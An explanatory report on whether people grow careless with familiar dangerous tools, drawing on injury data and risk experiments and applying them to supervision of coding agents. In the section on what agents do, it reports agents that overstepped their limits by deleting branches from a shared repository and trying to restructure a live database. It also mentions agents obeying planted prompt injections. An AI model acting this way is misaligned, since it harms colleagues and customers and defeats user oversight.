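# Do people grow careless with familiar tools? Injury data from dangerous machines and the supervision of coding and computer-use agents

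## The question and the terms it needs

Many people believe that dangerous tools are most likely to hurt someone once using them feels routine. A beginner is supposedly careful out of fear of the saw, while someone with twenty years of experience has stopped thinking about the blade. Gary Rogowski, who teaches woodworking in Portland, Oregon, tells students that beginners are at risk too. The people most at risk at a machine, Rogowski writes in Fine Woodworking's *When You Have Your Accident*, are the newest student, who often doesn't know what is about to go wrong, and Rogowski, who after so many years can "grow complacent and let my guard down". Rogowski's remedy is a set of fixed habits, such as using a push stick to keep the hand away from the blade whenever the gap between the blade and the saw's guide rail is narrower than a fist.

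A similar worry now comes up in software. Developers hand much of their work to AI agents that run commands and change files, and they have to supervise these agents, which fail less and less often. If people grow careless with familiar saws, perhaps they grow careless with familiar agents too. That argument holds only if people do grow careless with saws and the same pattern applies to agents.

Anecdotes won't settle the first part of the question. One reader responded to Rogowski's article with a story about a good day in the shop. The reader had just noticed how efficiently the work was going when the saw cut three-quarters of an inch off the reader's left thumb. But nobody counts the days on which an experienced woodworker felt the work was going just as well and had no accident.

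### Three claims inside one belief

The belief runs together three claims that can come apart:

- The rate claim: experienced people suffer more injuries per hour at the machine than newcomers do.
- The precaution claim: experienced people take fewer precautions.
- The share claim: experienced people make up most of the injured.

Missing fingertips among several veterans are some evidence for the share claim, and a veteran cutting a narrow strip with bare hands is some evidence for the precaution claim. Neither observation is much evidence for the rate claim, which is what people usually seem to mean when they call routine dangerous.

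An invented furniture factory with 20 first-year workers and 80 veterans shows how this works. Everyone spends 1,000 hours a year at the saw and makes ten narrow cuts an hour. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume injuries happen only on narrow cuts made without a push stick.

| | First-year workers | Veterans |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 80 |
| Hours at the saw | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Narrow cuts | 200,000 | 800,000 |
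| Share of those cuts without a push stick | 10% | 40% |
| Injuries | 2 | 4 |
| Injuries per 10,000 hours | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The veterans skip the push stick four times as often as the first-year workers, and four of the six injured are veterans, so the precaution claim and the share claim are both true here. The rate claim is false because a veteran is half as likely per hour to be injured as a first-year worker.

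Skill accounts for the difference in this example. The first-year workers made 20,000 cuts without the stick and had one injury per 10,000. The veterans made 320,000 such cuts and had one injury per 80,000. But if the veterans had skipped the stick on only 10% of their cuts, they would have made 80,000 risky cuts and could have expected one injury instead of four. Veterans can therefore have a low injury rate and still lose fingers because of bad habits.

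The veterans' share of injuries, meanwhile, depends heavily on how many people are in each group. If the factory had fifty first-year workers and fifty veterans, all behaving as before, the expected injuries would be 5 among the first-year workers and 2.5 among the veterans, and the veterans' share would drop from two-thirds to one-third.

### Measuring injuries, experience and care

The last row of the table is an injury rate, meaning injuries divided by exposure. Exposure is the amount of opportunity to come to harm, which a count of injuries alone does not account for. Researchers measure exposure in hours worked, number of workers or uses of the tool, and the choice can change the answer. For example, a rate per worker makes a full-time sawyer look worse than an apprentice who uses the saw one afternoon a week, even if every hour at the blade carries the same risk.

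Experience is harder to measure. Injury records usually give only a stand-in for it, job tenure, which is the time a worker has spent in the current job. A cabinetmaker with thirty years of practice who changed employers a few months ago has a tenure of a few months. Injured workers and workers who never take to the job also tend to leave, so workers with long tenure look safer even if nobody has learned anything. This report calls that effect selective departure.

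Different terms describe the ways care might slip. Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels better protected, as when a worker feeds wood faster after the shop fits a blade guard. Habituation means responding less to a warning or hazard after meeting it repeatedly without consequence. A worker reacts less to the hundredth beep than to the first, even without deciding to.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its chance of failure warrants. Suppose a check takes one minute and always finds the fault, and a missed fault wastes ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile if faults turn up more than once in 600 runs. A person who stops checking is sensible if the machine fails once in 5,000 runs and complacent if it fails once in 50. An observer who doesn't know the failure rate can't tell which from the person's behavior.

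### What coding and computer-use agents do

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code and also runs commands, edits files and uses other tools to finish a software task. With an ordinary chatbot, the model returns text and a person decides what to do with it. With agentic tools, as Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, describe them, the user delegates a task of many steps and the system carries out the steps. (Their data come from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.)

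An agent works in a loop. The user types a request, for example to repair a failing test, and the model proposes an action, such as opening a file. The program around the model carries out the action and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one, until it hands the work back to the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's own agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user request set off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. By an automated classifier's estimate, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it, including which commands to run). The direct damage comes from execution, so the user is mostly supervising choices made by the model.

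A computer-use agent operates a browser or desktop by reading the screen, clicking and typing. It can make mistakes such as sending the wrong email or submitting the wrong form. Many products now do both coding and computer use. OpenAI, for example, gave Codex built-in computer use in April 2026, according to *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 虎嗅.

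Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of what supervision is supposed to prevent, taken from the company's internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic attributed these incidents to overeager agents, which understand the goal but go further than the user would have allowed. An agent may also misjudge what an action will affect, follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or file (a prompt injection), or pursue a goal of its own.

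A permission prompt is a request for approval that an agent shows its user before it takes an action. The example in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code has a short description, "Run the test suite", then the exact command, then the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can answer yes, no, yes with an instruction not to ask again about commands of that form, or yes with a switch to a mode that has fewer prompts. Permission to edit files lapses when the session ends. But when the user answers "don't ask again" for a command, Claude Code usually saves a rule that covers every later session in the same project, so an approval that a tired user gave once can still apply months later.

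Auto-approval is any setting that lets an agent act without asking its user each time, and it comes in degrees. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user sees a prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Another mode allows file edits without a prompt but still requires one for most commands. The bypass mode skips nearly all prompts, and Anthropic recommends it only on isolated machines. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it classes as dangerous. If it blocks three in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

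On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). It has since extended the default to interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, according to its *Permission modes*. For studies of carelessness, this means that a developer may now see few prompts without having chosen to.

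A sandbox is an isolated workspace that limits what an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the Codex documentation, distinguishes the sandbox, which limits the files the agent can change and whether its commands can use the network, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask. In the usual setup for local work, Codex can edit files in the project folder and run routine commands there, and it asks for approval when a task needs more access. The "full access" setting removes both the sandbox limits and the approval requests.

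A prompt protects only a user who reads it, while a sandbox, like a fixed guard on a saw, keeps working when nobody is looking. But Anthropic points out that someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and that tasks which need the network break its isolation. The catch rate of a check, whether by a person, a second model or a sandbox, is the share of dangerous actions it stops before they take effect.

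By late 2026 agents are in common use. In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers from May to July, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% did so daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports lower use, 59% at any frequency, up from 31% a year earlier. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), developers estimated that agents wrote about 47% of their code outright. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) put weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for general office tasks, at 10 million in July. By September OpenAI counted over 35 million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). People are also giving agents longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex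 users who hand over at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

### What would count as a correct prediction

Suppose the machine records do show a pattern. It could "predict" the behaviour of developers in the sense of forecasting their precautions, or the accidents per action, or the total number of accidents. These correspond roughly to the precaution, rate and share claims about saws, and they can come apart in the same way. In symbols,

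total accidents = N × d × (1 − c)

where N is the number of actions that agents take, d is the share of those actions that are dangerous, and c is the catch rate. Accidents per action are d × (1 − c). A forecast about precautions concerns what developers do to keep c up: how many actions they review, how closely they look, which settings they choose.

In another invented example, a developer's first agent takes 10,000 actions in a year. One in 1,000 is dangerous, and the developer catches half of those, which leaves 5 accidents. Two years later, only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, but the developer has grown lax and catches only a tenth of those. Accidents per 10,000 actions have fallen from 5 to 0.9. But the developer now runs several agents all day, which together take 200,000 actions a year, so the total has risen to 18. A forecast that familiarity breeds carelessness would be right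 about this developer. A forecast of more accidents overall would also be right, mainly because the number of actions, N, grew, but a forecast of more accidents per action would be wrong.

A saw stays much the same while its user gains experience, but an agent changes every few months. If developers check less in December than in January, they may have become habituated, they may be responding sensibly to a better agent, or the vendor may have changed the default. A fairer test would compare new and long-standing users of the same agent in the same month. Selective departure could still distort the result, since developers who had a bad accident may have stopped using the agent.

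Approval rates are similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. One would expect a rate that high if users clicked without reading, but also if they were careful and the agent almost always proposed something harmless. To tell which is happening, a researcher has to show users a command known to be dangerous and count how many reject it.

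## Why repeated safe use might lower or raise risk

A person who uses a dangerous tool every day gets practice, which should make accidents rarer. But after many days without an accident, the person may conclude that the precautions are a waste of time, and that may make accidents more common. Both effects can occur in the same person at once, so the question is usually which is larger.

### Practice

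A new saw operator has to learn how hard to push, where to stand and how the saw sounds when the wood begins to pinch the blade. People usually improve fastest when a skill is new. If injury risk depended only on skill, injuries per hour would fall steeply in the first weeks or months of a job and then level off.

Part of the skill is noticing trouble early. Kahana-Levy and colleagues (2018) distinguish two kinds of driving hazard. Some are visible beforehand, such as a pedestrian on the pavement who then steps into the road. Others are hidden behind buildings or vehicles, and experience is key to picking up the cues to them. So an experienced driver who looks relaxed may be noticing more than a nervous learner.

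But practice mostly trains people for what happens often, so skill should protect them better against common failures than against rare ones. A sawyer who has made 50,000 clean cuts has had very little practice at handling kickback, when the blade catches the wood and throws it back at the operator.

### How little a clean record shows

Suppose each use of a tool carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, independent of the other uses. The chance of getting through n uses without an accident is then 0.999ⁿ, so about 61% of people who have used the tool 500 times have never had an accident with it. That share falls below half at 693 uses and is still 37% at 1,000.

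If 1,000 people each use the tool 500 times, they will have about 500 accidents between them, so their pooled experience is accurate. About 606 of them will have no accident, 304 will have one and 90 will have two or more, so most will put the risk at zero. Nobody can get the right answer from their own record, because the average is half an accident per person and each person's count is a whole number.

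A tool ten times safer than this one, with a risk of 1 in 10,000 per use, would give 500 clean uses about 95% of the time, compared with 61% for this one. The clean record therefore favours the safer tool by odds of only about 1.6 to 1, which justifies relaxing only slightly.

In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein estimated that for American motorists in the late 1970s, one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Drivers who left their belts off therefore saved some effort and came to no harm on almost every trip, which reinforced the habit. But over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of a fatal accident is about 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury is about 33%.

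Slovic and colleagues then gave 79 people, mostly students, either the single-trip figures or the lifetime figures. Of those who saw the lifetime figures, 39% expected to wear seat belts more. Only 10% of the single-trip group expected any change. The two groups also read opposite arguments about whether belts were worth the trouble, so the figures alone may not explain the gap. The researchers also warned that expecting to wear a belt more is not the same as doing so after another thousand safe trips.

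### Learning from outcomes

The arithmetic explains why most people have a clean record. How they act on one is a question for experiments.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 students to choose between pairs of gambles for small amounts of real money. Half of the students read the odds. The other half learned about the gambles by pressing two unlabelled buttons to see sample outcomes, as many times as they liked, before making one choice that counted. One pair offered a sure loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. The sure loss was slightly better on average, as a small precaution against an accident would be. It was chosen by 64% of the students who had read the odds, compared with 28% of those who had sampled.

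The samplers pressed the two buttons a median of 15 times in total, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. So perhaps they didn't misjudge rare events, but had seen too few of them. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error doesn't fully explain the effect. If people misjudge a risk only because they haven't seen the accidents, telling them the true rate should correct the mistake.

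Warning people about a rare danger seems to help, but less so after they have had a run of safe experience. In *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) had 62 people choose a hundred times between a button that always paid 10 cents and one that paid 13 cents but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15. Some read a warning with the exact odds at the start. Others read it after 50 choices and learned that the odds had been the same all along. Everyone knew the odds in the second half, but those warned late chose the risky button 19% more often, excluding four participants who had lost the $15. The difference was only marginally significant (p < .10), but Barron and colleagues found the same pattern across five experiments. Choosing the risky button wasn't foolish, since it paid slightly more on average, but it is odd that the timing of the warning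 affected how often people chose it.

Ido Erev, a co-author of several of these studies, describes another case in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*. People who could see the odds chose between a sure loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, which have the same average loss. The share who took the gamble rose from 49% before they saw any results to 65% after five rounds with results.

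Erev's explanation is that people act as if they consult only a small sample of their past experiences. If an event has probability p, a sample of k experiences will more likely than not contain no instance of it whenever

(1 − p)ᵏ > 0.5

If an event has a 1 in 20 chance of happening on each use, a sample of up to 13 uses will more likely than not contain no such event. For a 1 in 1,000 event, the same is true of samples of up to 692 uses. Someone who judges a saw's risk by the last dozen uses, or any dozen, will nearly always be relying on uses without an accident.

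*Click Or Skip* (Roth, Wänke and Erev, 2016) reports the experiment that comes closest to supervision. In each of 100 rounds, 48 participants could either accept a product straight away or check it first. Skipping the check earned 2 points in nine rounds out of ten and lost 11 in the other. Checking took away one point but prevented the big loss, so it earned more on average, 0.8 points a round against 0.7. The share of participants who checked fell from 71% in the first round to 54% in the second and 23% in the third, and averaged 41% over all 100 rounds.

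A tenth of a point, worth about a twentieth of a cent, may be too little reason to keep checking. In a companion experiment, checking usually gained a point but occasionally lost ten. People checked 64% of the time, although they would have done better never to check, which laziness wouldn't explain. In both experiments, people leaned towards whatever worked best in most rounds.

If that's right, reducing the cost of a check won't help much if it still usually finds nothing. Roth and colleagues tested this with 40 people on a harder task. Cutting the cost of checking by four-fifths raised the checking rate from 18% to 27%. A small bonus for checking, worth the same on average, raised it to 60%, because it made checking the best choice in three rounds out of four.

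Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions* (Plonsky, Roth and Erev, 2021) describes a 2006 study by Yechiam, Erev and Barron of car radios with panels that drivers can detach to make the radio less worth stealing. In the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars in Israel paid extra for this feature, but after two weeks most had stopped detaching the panel.

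If people drop a precaution after three rounds or two weeks, nearly everyone in a workplace has already dropped it, including most of the workers whom injury records count as new. Comparing first-year workers with ten-year veterans would then show the effect of skill, but almost none of the effect of losing the precaution.

An accident doesn't necessarily restore caution immediately. In experiments that Erev reviews, people responded least to a rare, extreme outcome three rounds after it and most 11 to 16 rounds after it. One explanation is that people rely on past situations that resemble the present one. Just after a rare loss, they can recall very few similar situations, and in most of those the next round went fine.

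### Putting off security updates

Aharonov-Majar, Rajivan and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures*, studied security updates. In two of their three experiments, participants ran a simulated system for 20 periods of 10 rounds each. They lost 100 points if security failed, but could install an update that removed the risk. For some participants, the update always deducted 10 points. For others, the deduction started at 10 and sometimes dropped to zero. The best policy was to update at the first opportunity.

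People updated less when the price of updating varied, and also when they had experience with the system before they had to choose. The varying price reduced updating because periods with free updates made people slower to learn the best policy, and because many participants behaved as if they planned to wait for a free update and then forgot about it. *Update now or later?* reports a similar experiment in which people also learned from experience to delay.

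Aharonov-Majar and colleagues suggest asking users to choose an update policy before they have any experience, and replacing optional updates with automatic ones. This is sensible if experience leads people to neglect the precaution, since they would decide once, while still worried. Whoever designs the default would also take over much of the user's job.

### Penalties that push people towards something worse

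So far the choice has been between taking a precaution and skipping it, but real users often have a third option that is worse than either. In *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020) gave 85 people a choice of three buttons. The safe one paid 1.35 points on average. A moderately risky one paid 2 points but had a 3% chance of losing 20, which counted as an accident. A very risky one paid 1.5 points and had a 6% chance of the same loss. The researchers then taxed the moderately risky button.

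| Tax on the moderately risky button | Chose safe | Chose moderately risky | Chose very risky | Accidents per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 50% | 7% | 1.9 |
| 0.4 points | 58% | 36% | 6% | 1.4 |
| 0.8 points | 63% | 14% | 23% | 1.8 |

The small tax worked, and the large one led even more people to play safe. But the large tax also cut the usual payoff of the moderately risky button to 1.2 points, below the 1.5 from the very risky one. The very risky button now paid more than the taxed one in 94% of rounds, and many people switched to it, although it was by far the worst option on average.

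In a second experiment with 161 people, the safe button paid a fixed amount. Raising the tax from 0.4 to 0.8 increased accidents in the last 75 rounds from 2.5% to 3.6% when the safe payoff was low, and from 1.9% to 2.3% when it was high. Similarly, too many permission prompts from a coding agent might drive some developers to the setting with none.

In the same data, however, accidents became rarer with practice. In the second experiment, with the high safe payoff and the large tax, the accident rate fell from 3.9% in the first 25 rounds to 2.3% in the rest. The danger was easy to notice because participants saw after every round what all three buttons would have paid, and the very risky button produced about six accidents per hundred rounds. People can learn caution from experience if it includes enough accidents, but it usually doesn't when the accident rate is 1 in 1,000.

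### Risk homeostasis

Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Ontario, proposed a different mechanism in the early 1980s. In his theory of risk homeostasis, people have a target level of risk. They act more boldly when they perceive less risk than their target and more carefully when they perceive more. The target depends on what they gain or lose by acting safely or riskily, so a courier paid per delivery should have a higher target than one paid by the hour.

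Under this theory, as a sawyer gets better at the job, the work starts to feel safer than it needs to, so the sawyer feeds the wood faster until the old level of risk returns. Injuries per hour stay about the same, but injuries per board fall because the sawyer cuts more boards per hour. The theory can therefore look right or wrong depending on whether a researcher measures injuries per hour or per board.

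Homeostasis is the extreme case of risk compensation. If a new guard would halve injuries among people who kept working as before, the actual reduction under risk compensation may be only 30% or 40%. Under strict homeostasis, there is no reduction in the long run unless something also changes the target level of risk. Nobody can observe that target directly, so if injuries do fall, a defender of the theory can always reply that the target must have fallen too.

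*Traffic Safety* (2004), on the Science Serving Society website, argues against the term "risk compensation" because it builds a mechanism into the name of the effect to be explained. It instead uses "human behavior feedback", which covers a wider range of responses.

People can adjust their caution only to the risk they perceive. If they judge a rare danger from a small sample of uneventful days, they will settle on the wrong level of caution, even if they adjust perfectly.

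### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was never supposed to damage them, but engineers found erosion on a ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, decided that the risk was acceptable and flew again. When they found more damage on later flights, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. They accepted a little more each time, and each successful flight made their previous decision look sound.

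Twenty-four missions had succeeded before the disaster. If every launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of catastrophe, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still have been 38%.

People often use Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance" for plain rule-breaking that becomes normal because nothing bad happens, as when a whole workshop stops using its push sticks. Vaughan's own case, the Challenger launch decision, is more troubling because the engineers mostly believed they were following the rules. In both versions, the group changes together. A newcomer to the workshop can learn that the push stick is optional by watching the others for a morning, without making 500 uneventful cuts first.

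For that reason, a comparison of new and experienced workers in the same shop could miss the effect, since both groups would be equally lax. Researchers would have to compare different shops or follow one shop over several years.

### How much harm lost vigilance can add

None of these theories gives the size of the damage. For that, the accident formula in the previous section needs one more term, for severity:

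H = N × q × (1 − c) × s

Here H is the expected harm, and s is the average severity of a dangerous action that gets through. N and c (the catch rate) are as before, and q is the share of dangerous actions, earlier written as d. For a saw, an action is a cut, and catching a dangerous one means stopping or correcting it before it does damage.

Harm per action is q × (1 − c) × s. If the operator loses all vigilance, c drops to zero and harm per action becomes q × s. Dividing the second by the first gives the most that lost vigilance can do:

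(q × s) / (q × (1 − c) × s) = 1 / (1 − c)

The more dangerous actions an operator used to catch, the more a loss of vigilance raises risk. If the operator caught 90% of them, losing all vigilance multiplies harm per action by 10. If the operator caught only 17%, the factor is 1 / 0.83, or about 1.2.

By the same formula, if a user stops checking altogether, q has to fall by the fraction c to keep the risk from rising. The tool must produce 90% fewer dangerous actions if the user had been catching 90% of them, but only 17% fewer if the user had been catching 17%.

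This limit assumes that q and s stay fixed, but a careless user may also give vaguer instructions or grant wider access, which would make dangerous actions more frequent or more harmful. It also assumes that the actions the user catches are no worse on average than those the user misses. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions, ten that would cost $100,000 each and ninety that would cost $1,000 each. A user who catches all ten of the expensive ones and seven of the others catches only 17% of the actions but lets through just $83,000 of damage. If that user stops looking, the damage is $1,090,000, about 13 times as much. A low catch rate is therefore reassuring only if we also know how harmful the caught actions would have been.

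### What has to carry over from machines to agents

Whether injury records from saws can tell us anything about the supervision of agents depends on four conditions.

Sawyers risk their own fingers, but people who supervise agents may not bear the harm from an accident. When a coding agent deletes branches from a shared repository, the lost work may belong to a colleague, and when it damages a live database, the customers may suffer most. In the experiments above, the person who skipped the precaution was usually the one who lost the points. Someone who doesn't expect to be harmed by an accident has less reason to check in the first place, and may start with a lower catch rate than a sawyer would. They would then have less vigilance to lose as the tool became familiar.

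How quickly and visibly things go wrong also matters. A saw injury is immediate, but a flaw that an agent puts into a program may surface months later, or in someone else's work, and until then the developer counts that day as free of accidents. Suppose each use carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident. After 500 uses, about 61% of people will have had no accident, but if users find out about only one accident in five, about 90% will know of none. Developers who skip a check also rarely learn what it would have found, whereas the participants whose accidents fell with practice saw every outcome they had passed up.

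Agents change so often that a developer's experience with one may come mostly from versions that no longer exist. That could make the developer too careful with a better model, or too trusting when a new version can access something the old one couldn't.

The last condition is whether use builds skill at spotting failures. A sawyer holds the wood and can feel it bind. A developer who hands the work to an agent practises giving instructions and judging finished results, which may or may not help them recognise a destructive command in the middle of a long task. If it doesn't, the machine injury records could be a misleading guide to the risk of supervising agents. Injury rates could fall with experience because sawyers' skill more than makes up for their carelessness, while developers grow just as careless without gaining that skill.

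## Injury rates by time in the job

In most workforce records, injury rates fall with time in the job, steeply in the first few months and slowly after that. This is the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity made people careless enough to outweigh their growing skill. It is less clear how much of the fall comes from experience itself, and whether rates climb again after decades in the same job.

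### The first months

The best-known figures come from Ontario. In *Trial by fire*, Breslin and Smith (2006) divided the number of lost-time claims (workers' compensation claims for injuries that kept someone off work) by employment figures from a labour force survey. After adjusting for age, sex, occupation and industry, they found that workers in their first month had over four times the claim rate of workers with more than a year in the job.

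The Institute for Work & Health's *“Newness” and the risk of occupational injury* (2009) reports that the injury claim rate in the first month of a job was five times the rate after a year for men and 3.3 times for women. By the second month, the claim rate had dropped to just over half its first-month level, which was still double the rate after a year.

Breslin and Smith counted only first claims, so that an injury from an earlier job couldn't explain a new one. But the survey of workers presumably still included people who had claimed before. Long-serving workers are more likely to have an earlier claim, so counting only first claims probably makes them look somewhat safer than they are.

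In *Examining job tenure and lost-time claim rates in Ontario, Canada*, Morassaei, Breslin and colleagues (2013) found that the gap between new and established workers did not narrow from 1999 to 2008, though claim rates generally fell. The Institute for Work & Health's *Study finds persistence of higher injury risk for new workers* (2012) reports that workers in their first month still had over three times the risk of established workers, and that the risk was highest for new workers over 45. Youthful recklessness therefore can't be the main explanation, but poor instruction may be part of it. In a Canadian survey described in the Institute's 2009 briefing, over 75% of workers in their first year with an employer said they had received no health and safety training.

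British figures follow a similar curve. The table gives injuries per 100,000 workers per year for 2006/07 to 2010/11, from HSE's *Analysis of the impact of job tenure on workplace injury rates*. (HSE is the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and the data come from a household survey.)

| Time in the job | All industries | Production | Construction | Services | Public sector |
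|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 8,270 | 5,030 | 10,800 | 5,590 | 4,360 |
| 6 to 12 months | 3,320 | 4,170 | 4,150 | 2,800 | 2,560 |
| 1 to 5 years | 2,680 | 3,660 | 3,370 | 2,270 | 2,460 |
| Over 5 years | 2,540 | 2,930 | 3,440 | 2,000 | 2,630 |

The figure of 8,270 looks wrong. It could be the average of the four industries only if more than half of Britain's new workers were in construction. The separate industries are probably a better guide, where the newest workers were injured at 1.7 to 3.1 times the rate of workers with over five years in the job. Even these ratios are rough, because HSE scaled up the injuries of people with less than a year in the job to a full year, multiplying by four for someone who had been there three months, and because the margin of error for new construction workers runs from 7,050 to 14,560.

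The most recent large set of figures comes from an American insurer. Travelers (2026) analysed more than 1.2 million compensation claims from 2021 to 2025 and found that first-year employees accounted for about 37% of injuries, rising to 44% in construction and 51% in restaurants. These are shares, so they need a denominator. In January 2024 about 22% of American workers had been with their employer for less than a year, according to QualityInfo's *Employee Tenure (Still) Averages Four Years*. If the insurer's customers have a typical workforce, the ratio of the two injury rates is

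(37 / 22) / (63 / 78) ≈ 2.1

so first-year workers had about twice the injury rate of everyone else. The customers may not be typical, and a firm with high turnover would have more new workers to injure. The same data also show how the belief about experienced workers survives. About 63% of the injured had been with their employer for more than a year, so most people who hear about an accident at work hear about an experienced worker.

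Some figures can't be converted this way. *Active learning and sector-specific simulations mitigate the first-month injury risk*, a review of young workers' safety, cites a finding that 67% of accidents in Bhutanese technical institutes happened to people employed for less than a month. That may mean the risk is very high in the first month, or only that most people there were new.

### A survival model of 81,301 aluminium workers

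New workers differ from experienced ones in many ways besides experience, so a better comparison follows the same people as they gain it. In *Piecewise exponential models to assess the influence of job-specific experience*, Kubo, Cullen and colleagues (2013) followed 81,301 hourly workers at 207 American plants of a global aluminium company. Between 1996 and 2007 the workers held 191,692 jobs and had 31,456 acute injuries, such as cuts, burns and fractures. About 72% of the injuries needed only first aid.

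Time in the job restarted from zero whenever a worker's job title changed significantly, so someone who had packed metal for twenty years and then moved to a press counted as inexperienced.

The usual tool for data of this kind is the Cox model. It concerns the hazard, which is the rate of injury at a given moment among people still under observation, and it splits the hazard into two parts:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

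Here t is time in the job, h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that everyone shares, x stands for a worker's characteristics, such as sex or type of plant, and β measures how much those matter. The model estimates β by going through the injuries one at a time. When a worker has an injury at, say, seven months, the model compares that worker with everyone else under observation at seven months. The probability that worker i was the one injured is

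exp(βxᵢ) / Σ exp(βxⱼ)

where the sum runs over everyone in the comparison. The baseline h₀(t) is the same for all of them, so it cancels.

That is convenient for a researcher who wants to know whether smelters are more dangerous than other plants. But in this study t is experience. Everyone in each comparison has seven months of it, and whatever experience does to risk sits inside h₀(t), the part that has just cancelled. (A Cox model whose clock ran on age or calendar date could treat experience as an ordinary characteristic.)

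Kubo and colleagues therefore modelled the baseline directly. The simplest version, an exponential model, makes h₀ constant, which would be right if experience had no effect. A two-piece exponential model allows one change:

h₀(t) = λ₁ in the first 12 months, and λ₂ afterwards

With no other variables in the model, each λ is the number of injuries divided by the months worked at that stage. For example, 13 injuries per 1,000 worker-months in the first year and 10 per 1,000 later would give a ratio λ₁/λ₂ of 1.3, meaning the hazard is 30% higher in the first year.

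The researchers compared the models on a third of the workers, whom they had set aside for this test. Allowing a change at 12 months improved the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by 108 with one extra parameter. A Weibull model, in which the hazard rises or falls smoothly, improved it by only 2.6. When the researchers estimated the time of the change from the data, the best fit was 19 months, but the estimate varied so much between resampled datasets (a standard deviation of 13 months) that it provides little evidence about when a person stops being new.

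The estimated effect depended on how the researchers handled missing data. The company had measured the physical demands of jobs at only 11 of the 207 plants, and heavy work is an important cause of injury. Among the 13,427 workers with complete records, the hazard was 32% higher in the first year of a job than afterwards (95% confidence interval 26% to 38%). But these workers were older than the rest, had longer service and were more often men. To include all 81,301 workers, the researchers used multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values predicted from the other data and combines the results. This gave an estimate of 25% (23% to 28%).

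Both estimates allow for the fact that some workers have more injuries than others at every stage. They give each worker a personal multiplier on the hazard, called a frailty. Adding it reduced the estimated effect of inexperience.

A group's injury rate can fall over time even if no worker becomes safer, because workers who are injured more often may leave sooner. Suppose 50 new workers each average one injury per 100 months, another 50 each average three, and these rates never change. The group starts with an average of two injuries per 100 months. If 40 of the safer workers and only 20 of the others are still in the job a year later, the average among those who remain is 1.67, so the newcomers' rate looks 20% higher than the veterans'. A frailty model can correct much of this bias because it uses repeated observations of the same worker, but only to the extent that its assumptions about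 how workers differ are right.

Kubo and colleagues found that the first-year excess rose from 32% to 62% when they counted only injuries serious enough that the employer had to report them to the federal safety regulator. This may be because inexperience leads to worse injuries, or because new workers don't report minor ones. They also found that a person's first job at the company was about 10% less risky than later ones, other things being equal. So the extra first-year risk applied to established employees who changed jobs as well as to new recruits.

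The excess of 25% or 32% covers a whole year and Ontario's fourfold gap covers a single month, so both could be true of the same workers. Suppose new workers' risk is four times the veterans' level in the first month, twice that level in the second and equal to it for the remaining ten. Their average risk for the year is then (4 + 2 + 10) / 12, or about 1.33 times the veterans' level. The close match with the 32% figure is partly luck, since the injuries and industries differ and real risk probably falls more gradually.

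The aluminium study did not adjust for the hours each person worked in a month. It also assumed a constant hazard after the first year, so it could not show whether risk fell for ten years and then rose.

### Experience from earlier jobs

A cabinetmaker with thirty years of practice who has just changed employers counts as a beginner when experience is measured by job tenure. In *Job tenure and work injuries*, Bena, Giraudo and colleagues (2013) tested how much that matters by linking Italian social security histories, which go back to 1985, with records of injuries that caused more than three days' absence. The sample was 58,271 men in manual jobs or apprenticeships who started 115,277 contracts between 1998 and 2003.

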